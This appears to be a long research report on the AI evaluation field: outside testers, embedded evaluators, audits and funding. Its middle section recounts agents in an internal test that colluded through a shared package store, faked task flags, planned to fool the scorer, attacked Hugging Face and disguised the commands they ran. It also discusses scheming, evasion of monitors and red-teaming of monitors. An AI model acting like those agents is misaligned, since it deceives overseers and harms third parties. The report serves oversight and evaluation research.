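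Both organizations warned against taking the evidence at face value. A language model learns from a lot of human writing about feelings, and its developer then trains it to talk about itself in a particular way. Either process could lead it to write that it feels curious even if it feels nothing. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*, a sceptical essay, compares interviewing a model to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky.

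Eleos largely accepts this objection. Its article on the assessment, cited in *Not a Self-Report* (Parker, 2026), is titled "Why Model Self-Reports Are Insufficient — and Why We Studied Them Anyway". In a podcast interview summarized by Rodriguez, Long called self-reports noisy and easy to manipulate but still a useful starting point for some purposes. He had some hope that they would improve, because larger models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal processing. A model's statements about itself might then partly reflect what is happening inside it, but that would not show that it feels anything.

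An interviewer can at least check whether the answers depend on how the question is asked. If a model claims to be conscious in 80 percent of conversations where the interviewer seems to expect it, but in only 10 percent where the interviewer seems doubtful, its answers mostly reflect the interviewer. If both figures were 40 percent, the answers would depend less on the interviewer, but the developer's training might have set that rate.

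Eleos later assessed Claude Mythos Preview, again mainly through interviews. *Eleos AI Research*, a digest of the findings, reports that the model was much less suggestible about its welfare than Opus 4. This makes its answers easier to study, though it is still unclear what they mean. The model readily used the language of experience but usually added that it was uncertain whether it had experiences.

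No documents show that Anthropic influenced Eleos's founding, and model welfare was Long's own subject. Anthropic's influence on Eleos's work is clearer, because no outsider could have assessed either model before release without Anthropic's permission. Eleos could have interviewed public models without Anthropic's help, but the results would have been less likely to affect a release or appear in a system card.

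Eleos also has fewer potential clients than the other specialists. A bank has good reason to pay for protection against jailbreaks, but little reason to pay for an opinion on whether its chatbot has interests. Developers' incentives are hard to predict. A finding that a model might suffer could be expensive to act on, but it could also bring attention to a company that wants a reputation for taking the question seriously.

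### How much depended on the developers

In biology, developers mostly hired existing experts. Had they never bought outside tests, Gryphon could have kept advising governments and SecureBio could have kept monitoring wastewater. But developers also gave SecureBio reasons to expand its AI team and write tests for developers to use.

Gray Swan's founders could have stayed in university research, but without early work for developers they might never have built the Arena. Gray Swan and Haize would both have found it harder to win their first customers without that work, although their original ideas did not come from developers. Anthropic seems to have been the first major client for model welfare work. Eleos would probably have existed anyway, but it would have had little chance to examine a model before its release.

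## Embedded evaluators and required audits in 2026

Most outside testers have examined models shortly before release. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company used only internally carried out most of the attack. As METR had warned in January 2025, testing before release comes too late to prevent this kind of harm. Within two months of the attack, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

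### What happened in July

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but the agents shared a store of software packages and noticed each other's activity there. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

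Within hours they had worked out how to generate flags without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, so they divided up the work of finding a way to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

A tester with API access to one finished model could hardly have predicted this. The attack required impossible tasks, a shared package store and hundreds of agents running at once, and a tester outside the company would not have known about any of them.

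Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. The second invitation was to give them a fuller set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although METR calls those agents "often-unreliable".

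OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigation covered and kept its own response to the incident out of its scope. It could also remove non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the engagement. METR's private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public one. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, which a small tester would struggle to buy. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that it considered the risk that other developers would stop inviting investigators when it made some of its editorial decisions.

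In July METR had described the access a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An evaluator already working inside the company could have much of this access before anything went wrong.

### Anthropic's choice of evaluators

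On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most capable models and promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly pledged to do the same. Both companies promised access close to an employee's. Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

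Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture has many other clients, so it could lose Anthropic's evaluation fees far more easily than a small tester could. But the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, so a harsh report could damage a much larger relationship. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict with Enron. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess.

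Some critics also doubted that a consultancy was qualified for the job. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' qualifications needed to be much more standardized, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. Without an agreed standard, Anthropic decides for itself whether its evaluator is competent.

In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access for safety reviews, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. Under Anthropic's scheme, evaluators with this access can publish without the company's permission. METR takes no payment for such reviews, and Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs.

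Six METR researchers received the access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners. This is a good reason not to treat METR's findings as an assessment of all of Anthropic. But METR learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack with three people, because it had narrow questions to answer.

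### OpenAI's agreements in November

OpenAI's preparations began badly. By October it had fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them where to look.

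On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
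| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts | One training run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

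METR and OpenAI were still negotiating a broader assessment of the company's monitoring. OpenAI and Transluce intended to arrange a second assessment with wider access, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027.

Apollo will have six researchers working inside OpenAI and will publish two reports. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says the researchers can see relevant code, datasets and training results, and can query partly trained versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names.

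OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for their conclusions. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect those conclusions. It may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms are better for readers than OpenAI's 2025 supplier terms, which let OpenAI refuse approval for any reason.

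The pilots still fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz welcomes them but points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and can talk only to certain staff. They will mostly see what OpenAI has agreed to show them, without the chance an employee might have to come across a worrying discussion by accident. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Balesni said he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had promised them much more.

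It is unclear what OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. Goodfire's position is particularly awkward because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion, about four times its last known valuation. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part of the project looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right because the main audience for that work is inside OpenAI.

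### The four claims Apollo wants to check

Apollo Research published three posts on embedded evaluation between 29 September and 1 October, before it signed with OpenAI. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims, then report the results publicly. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on the developer's decisions.

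Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to scheming, and in particular to models that try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them or their successors. Apollo argues that to continue development safely, a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
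- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The company would detect any reasoning about subversion.

Checking the claim about training would require the kind of data inspection that Apollo Research proposed in July for its training-run assessments. Outside testers already have experience checking the second claim, but evaluation awareness makes their results less reliable. Apollo therefore argues that evaluators also need to study the model's internal workings. Earlier training checkpoints could also help if the model was worse at recognizing tests at that stage.

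The claim about internal use is especially hard to prove because the evaluator must show that something never happened. If a model attempted subversion in 1 of every 1,000 runs, an evaluator who read 3,000 runs at random would still have a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In 10 million runs, the same rate would mean 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would therefore need automated monitors to search all the records, and would need to know how often the monitors miss an attempt.

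That makes the third claim depend on the fourth. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one of Redwood's spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. The records may also be unreliable. In about 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. The deceptions METR saw were all small, but an evaluator who trusted the transcripts completely would have missed them.

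A public report organized around claims would let readers see which ones the evaluator confirmed, rejected or could not check. Developers would also find it harder to present a narrow test as general approval. But evaluators who check only an agreed list may miss problems that are not on it. METR's original proposal to OpenAI, a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, would have covered some of these. The two approaches could work well together if developers allowed both.

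### Apollo's interest in the argument

Apollo Research has a commercial interest in embedded evaluation, because months of work inside a company should bring in more money than a week of testing. On 29 September it said it had spent the past couple of months working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, and seven weeks later it had an agreement with OpenAI. All four claims also concern scheming, which is Apollo's specialty, and a cyber or biology tester would probably have proposed different ones.

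The case for embedding is still convincing. The Hugging Face attack involved an internal model and faults in how OpenAI ran its tests, and outsiders could not have examined either through an ordinary API. Charnock and colleagues, who don't have Apollo's commercial stake, reach a similar conclusion. They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. They also recommend continuous scrutiny, which OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots do not provide, along with detailed public reports at least every three months and clear procedures for raising urgent concerns.

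Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff for months may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating evaluators might help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

Better access also won't make the tests reliable. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to show that results apply outside the test settings. Anka Reuel of Stanford University, a co-author of Charnock's paper, says that broadening an evaluation from one model to many agents adds sources of variation. Embedded evaluators would often face this added variation, because companies increasingly use agents in groups.

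### From voluntary promises to required audits

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their pledges, so testers cannot count on the work continuing. In June Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw unsafe models, much as the US aviation regulator can keep unsafe aircraft out of service. Governments and companies had adopted or proposed only weaker measures by late 2026.

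The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it and promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Each company can choose its own auditor and would presumably pay for the work. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, mostly because the accord commits it to much less than Altman promised.

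Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have a stronger reason to use outside evaluators, because they rely on the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The developer finds and appoints the evaluator, and normally pays for the work. If it searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, the Code lets it go ahead without one. The shortage of evaluators can therefore weaken the requirement, and each new qualified organization makes the exception harder to use.

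Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic supported, would require independent audits every year from 2028. This could create the most dependable demand, since a developer that disliked one report could not skip the next year's audit. But the developer would presumably still choose and pay its own auditor, and could hire a more lenient one the following year. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits had the same weakness before the reform.

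California's AB 1405 proposes a public register of AI auditors, which could help buyers and the public find out who offers audits. The register alone would not require developers to buy audits or change who selects and pays the auditors, so it would probably help auditors' credibility more than their income.

### Who can do this work

Embedded evaluation suits organizations that can spare several people for months. The hypothetical tester from the first section has 16 staff, who each cost $250,000 a year. Sending six of them to one developer for four months would cost $500,000 in pay. If a second developer asked for the same, only four people would be left for all other work. Accenture, by contrast, could easily supply a dozen people.

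The work can also require a lot of computing. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that testing several agents on one cybersecurity benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting the engineers' time. The paper also describes an influx of people into evaluation, which suggests growing interest in the field but doesn't show that the newcomers can find paid work.

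Security may be another barrier. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A new group holding a developer's unreleased models or training data would be an attractive target and probably have weaker defences. Working on site reduces this risk because the developer can keep the material on its own machines, but the group must then find people whom the developer trusts with its secrets and who can work at its offices.

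Apollo Research is better placed for this than it was a year earlier. In May 2026, it announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and said it was hiring for many roles. The announcement came four months before the pledges, so it was not a response to them. Apollo was also hiring for its monitoring work, which gave it another reason to expand.

Non-profits also need donors if developers expect them to cover their own costs. METR can cover its costs because donors made large commitments to it in 2026, partly so that it could investigate incidents and evaluate monitoring systems. A small non-profit without such support would have to charge developers or turn down the work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

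All five organizations that Anthropic and OpenAI chose existed before the September pledges. A founder starting then would have had only two months to hire a team and win a developer's trust before OpenAI signed its agreements. A yearly audit requirement from 2028 would give new organizations more time to prepare and a better idea of how much work to expect. Until then, newcomers may find it easier to lend a specialist to an established tester, as Redwood did when its researcher joined METR's Hugging Face investigation.

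## How far access and revenue explain what was founded and studied

There is no public record of a developer asking anyone to found a testing organization. Some of these organizations may still exist because of developers, since founders can expect access or fees, and donors may give more readily when developers seem willing to cooperate. The table compares the dates and funders. "Undisclosed" means an organization or its customers have kept a fact private, while "unclear" means the fact is uncertain but may be public somewhere.

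| Organization | Founded | First known developer access | First known developer payment | Main early funder | Legal form | Main change of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | By July 2022 as a project of ARC; independent since December 2023 | GPT-4, before March 2023 | None; accepts free tokens | Unclear at ARC; Audacious Project from October 2024 | Nonprofit | From replication tests to time horizons, then whole companies |
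| Apollo Research | May 2023 | OpenAI's fine-tuning API, by May 2024 | During 2024; amounts undisclosed | Open Philanthropy | Sponsored nonprofit; public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Interpretability team gone; research on how scheming arises now comes before tests |
| Irregular | 2023 | OpenAI's o3, by 2025 | By September 2025; fees undisclosed | Sequoia Capital, in the first announced round | Company | Added help with training safer models |
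| SecureBio | By 2022 | Unclear; 2025 at the latest | By 2025, partly through the AI Safety Fund | Unclear | Nonprofit | Added AI tests and lists for filtering training data |
| Gryphon Scientific | Before 2016 | Claude, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear; long advised the US government | Consultancy, part of Deloitte since 2024 | Added AI tests |
| Gray Swan | 2024 | Unclear | By October 2024 | Unclear | Company | Public red-teaming contest, then security products |
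| Haize Labs | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic used its tools within six months | General Catalyst | Company, sold to Beacon in 2026 | From safety tools to business software |
| Eleos | 2024 | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Nonprofit | Added welfare assessments before release |

### Founding before access

Where the dates are firm enough to compare, the organization came before the demand from developers. When OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4, Barnes was already hiring for the project that became METR. SecureBio and Gryphon worked on biological risks before developers wanted AI tests. The order is less informative for Gray Swan and Haize Labs, because developers were using their work in the same year they were founded.

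This makes it unlikely that developers commissioned these organizations, but founders could still have acted in the hope of access. The best evidence of that is Apollo's 2023 announcement, which its founders, Hobbhahn and colleagues, wrote before they had any known contract. They said they had enough money to start but were $1.4 million short for the first year, and could use another $7 million to $10 million. They wanted pilot projects with developers to get early feedback on their methods, and expected their move from research into auditing to depend heavily on access to the most capable models. They therefore planned for access from the start. They also considered earning revenue, but had concerns about it.

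METR's founders seem to have counted on access less. In its correction about the GPT-4 pilot, METR said it wanted to write tests that governments, developers' own staff or other outsiders could run, and that it would be happy for others to enter the field. METR wrote this after the project had begun, so the statement is weaker evidence than a founding document. Irregular's founders have explained their motives only in hindsight, so their account is weaker evidence still.

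### Could they have survived without developers?

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued in 2024 that METR seemed to have had no special access since testing GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. If that is right, METR became independent during a period without early access. The claim is hard to check because METR keeps its relationships with developers confidential. METR did say in its correction that it had no formal testing arrangements with developers, though some had given it non-public access and computing credits. It could evidently keep going without guaranteed access, but donors may have supported it because they expected access to return.

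Apollo Research could probably have survived its first years without developers' fees. Its 2023 appeal put the annual cost of a researcher at $150,000 to $250,000, including salary and computing. At those rates, Open Philanthropy's two grants, about $3.7 million in total, would fund a team of 15 for 12 to 20 months. Apollo had other donors too. It would probably have grown more slowly without fees, and it would have had to test models already on sale if developers had not given it access to unreleased ones.

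Irregular, by contrast, could hardly have raised $80 million without its access to the leading developers, because its investors were paying partly for that access. Without it, the founders might have built an ordinary cybersecurity company instead.

Revenue therefore explains little about why the nonprofits exist. Access explains somewhat more, mainly because Apollo's founders planned around it. Expected revenue probably mattered a great deal for the companies, but none has published a plan from its first months that would confirm this.

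### Research that needed a developer

Access had a clearer effect on what these groups studied, since some of the work was impossible without it, regardless of funding. Without access, METR could not have reviewed Anthropic's risk reports against the company's private evidence or compared the internal agents of four developers. It also needed access for a test it reported in March 2026, in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

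Access also changed which questions Apollo Research thought it could answer. In its May 2026 update, Apollo said it had shown that models can start reasoning at length about oversight during a developer's normal training, without anyone intending it. It found such questions much easier to study than a year earlier because it now had natural examples, whereas researchers would usually have had to create the behaviour artificially before. Developers could influence this research without requesting it, because their models supplied the examples.

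However, much of the testers' best-known work, such as METR's time-horizon measurements and Apollo's finding that several models could scheme, needed little or no early access. Early access mainly affected how soon these results came out and whether they influenced a release.

### What changed after the contracts

If developers' money had redirected Apollo, its early plans should differ from its later work, and in some ways they do. In 2023 Apollo wanted to hire one researcher for its evaluations team, one for interpretability and one who could do either. By 2026 it no longer listed an interpretability team. But Apollo had received some donor money for interpretability, which Open Philanthropy named as one of three areas of focus for its second grant.

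Another project suggests that developers did not determine everything Apollo Research studied. In its first year, Apollo tried to build a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a fault so that they can study how it arises. It wanted to show from start to finish how training that rewards only results could make a model deceptive. By May 2024 it had narrowed the project to a much smaller part of the question because the whole was too big. The subject became more important to Apollo in 2026, when it made the science of scheming its first priority even though it had paying customers for tests. On 3 December 2026 it featured work on why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. If revenue had determined Apollo's priorities, tests would more likely have stayed first.

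Doing work that developers were unlikely to buy is another sign of independence. METR argued that pre-deployment testing, the service developers were most willing to arrange, was not enough. This makes it plausible that independent funding has been "crucial" to choosing its most promising research, as METR says. Apollo's governance team has written about the risks of companies using their own models internally, and planned to spend much of 2026 on automated AI research. Developers might pay for some of this work to improve their reputations, but philanthropy still funds part of Apollo's governance work, which suggests that customers alone would not support it.

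Irregular has published less work that its customers would have been reluctant to fund. This may be because its revenue comes from those customers, but a company that sells security tests would probably study similar subjects anyway.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* describes a different mix of funding. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but it also has contracts with large AI companies such as Google, and it created a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. Epoch says it chooses such projects to improve society's understanding of where AI is heading. A developer can affect which benchmark gets built even when it provides a minority of a group's funding. The same benchmark may also serve the group's own purpose, so it is hard for outsiders to separate the developer's influence from the group's own priorities.

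### Other reasons for the same pattern

Philanthropic grants explain the early nonprofits better than developers' payments do, because the grants came first and were large enough to pay whole teams. But donors' preferences may depend partly on developers'. A commenter under *What's the deal with evals*, a forum discussion, speculated that funders like evaluations because they produce something concrete to point to, while a grant for theory may produce nothing. The commenter also guessed that funders might like evaluations because AI companies do, which makes the tests more likely to be used and keeps relations friendly. No funder has confirmed either guess. If the second is right, developers could influence the field without paying anyone.

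Government demand also came early. For the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model deceived its main user under pressure. The demonstration drew attention from lawmakers and regulators, and the UK AI Security Institute then hired Apollo to build deception tests. Apollo mentioned that contract in May 2024, months before it reported any income from developers. In 2026 it planned an office in Washington, citing significantly increased interest from the US government. Governments may also influence what testers study, since a tester that sells to them has reason to follow their priorities. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, observes that the official institutes in the UK and US have moved from "safety" towards "security".

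Another explanation is that evaluation was easier. Apollo prepared its summit demonstration within about six months of its founding, while its interpretability framework took about nine months and produced mostly negative results. A leader who had to keep raising money would notice the difference, whoever was paying. *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that the field selects for people who work on easy problems, and that researchers flinch away from hard ones. It also gives the example of a laboratory head who hears two accounts of the risk and endorses the one more compatible with continuing to race. The essay is about alignment research in general, so it does not show that the preference for easy problems affects evaluation more than other subjects. Apollo's first year is better evidence, though it is only one case.

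The founders' views of the risk best explain which subjects their groups studied. Before it tested GPT-4, Barnes's team was asking how close models were to being able to seek power, and Apollo chose deception before it had customers. General demand for tests would not explain why one group chose replication and the other deception. But some founders may have formed these views while working at developers, so that employment may have influenced the field before access or fees did. Barnes had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Brundage's time at OpenAI helped lead him to found AVERI.

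These explanations overlap, and a grant could hardly have produced Apollo without founders who cared about deception. But together they imply that revenue played a smaller role in the nonprofits' origins than one might guess from their current customers.

### Did evaluation draw people from other safety work?

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that access and revenue did shape what was founded and studied, and that the result was harmful. Its author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, and suggests that donors support the group instead. The essay argues that tests prevent harm only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models. Since no such law exists, it argues that people who care about extinction should work on passing one, and that evaluation has taken attention and resources away from that work. It also objects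 that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that its research is safe.

Readers disputed much of this. One pointed out that AI laws do exist, including the EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and claimed that evaluators had often helped get them passed. The same reader compared AI with medicine, where US drug makers did not have to prove both safety and effectiveness until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker rules. On this view, evaluators are helping to prepare for stronger rules. Another reader argued that lawmakers find it easier to require tests when organizations that can run them already exist.

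The laws these readers cited are much weaker than the ban the essay refers to, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as regulation. The essay also says that evaluators test developers' models for free, which is true of METR but not of Apollo or Irregular. Neither side gives figures on displacement. Settling that question would require knowing what the evaluators' staff would otherwise have done and where the evaluators' donors would have given.

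Some indirect evidence concerns staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes says METR has to pay for people who might otherwise work at frontier developers. Hiring them does not obviously take anyone from independent safety research, although some would have worked on safety at those companies. Movement in the other direction also complicates the claim, since Apollo lost people to industry and its interpretability leader continued similar research at Goodfire.

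The money probably came from both existing AI safety donors and new ones. Apollo's first large donors already supported AI safety and could have given their money to another group in the field. METR's $17 million through the Audacious Project is more likely to have been new to the field. A reader of Barnes's appeal took this funding as a sign that METR could attract donors from outside effective altruism, the movement behind much early AI safety funding. The reader considered such donations especially valuable because the donors would otherwise have spent the money less well, and for the same reason tentatively advised individual effective altruists to give elsewhere. METR also lists among its supporters the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, both better known for other causes.

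Evaluation may therefore have increased total funding while still taking some of the older money, which would be consistent with both the critic's complaint and the reply to it. The critic would need to show that work on legislation lost more than it gained, since evaluators' results have sometimes helped campaigners. The essay itself says that ControlAI has occasionally used these results, but found experts' public warnings about extinction more useful.

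### The organizations that system cards leave out

All of this evidence comes from organizations that succeeded. System cards do not always name the testers that got access, and they do not list groups that asked for it and got no reply, or groups that nobody founded because the prospects looked poor.

Developers choose which groups get early access, and this can make their influence on what groups study look greater than it is. Suppose 30 groups seek early access, of which 20 measure models' abilities and 10 study training methods. Developers accept nine of the first kind and one of the second. Of the outside testers listed in system cards, 90 percent would then measure abilities, compared with 67 percent of applicants. A reader might conclude that access had pushed groups towards measuring abilities, even though no group had changed its plans.

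The same gap can also hide developers' influence. If five of the rejected groups had given up other research to apply, developers would have changed those groups' research without giving them a model. A founder might also abandon a plan because every likely customer wanted something else, which would leave no organization to study.

Confidentiality makes the missing cases harder to find. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which apply to METR's access, developer relationships, policy work and funding. METR may therefore have trouble saying when a developer has turned it down.

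The UK government also says little about which companies give it early access to their models. In January 2026 it was asked in a written parliamentary question, filed under *Artificial Intelligence*, whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the AI Security Institute the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, a policy that would also keep a company's refusal secret.

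### Refused and withdrawn access

The best-documented refusal involves a government body rather than a new organization. Anthropic declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September 2026. eWeek and ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* both rely on a Financial Times report with unnamed sources. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, and similar US organizations got access. Anthropic offered the model only to approved partners, with relaxed safeguards, so an outside check would have been particularly useful.

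The report raised fears that American developers were becoming protectionist. Nothing in it suggests Anthropic was punishing the institute for an unwelcome finding. But the institute had worked with Anthropic before, so even an existing relationship did not guarantee access.

Similar complaints date back to 2024. At the 2023 summit, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that governments and companies would test new models together before release, but the companies' exact commitments never became public. In 2024, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Press reports that OpenAI and Meta had not shared their next models with the British institute relied on unnamed people, and others disputed them privately, so the number of refusals is uncertain.

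Access can also be too limited to be of much use for testing. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro with outside groups before release, but only after safety training. The groups could not retrain either model, and 1.0 Ultra also kept its safety filters. They would appear on a list of testers with access, although these limits left them poorly placed to find out what the models could do if misused.

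The clearest case of withdrawn access came in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations after the incidents in Irregular's test environments. The halt affected testers who had done nothing wrong, but it was temporary and had an obvious safety reason.

There is no comparable public case of a developer cutting off a tester because of its findings. The critic of evaluation regimes says insiders told him they could not publicly criticize AI companies without losing API access, but he does not name them or describe an incident. METR has said openly that it worried about its relationships with developers, so the fear is real. Some testers have criticized models and kept their access. SecureBio published serious concerns about GPT-5.5 and later tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo warned Anthropic about Claude Opus 4 and later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. These cases suggest that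 retaliation is not routine, but a contract might prevent a tester that lost access from saying so.
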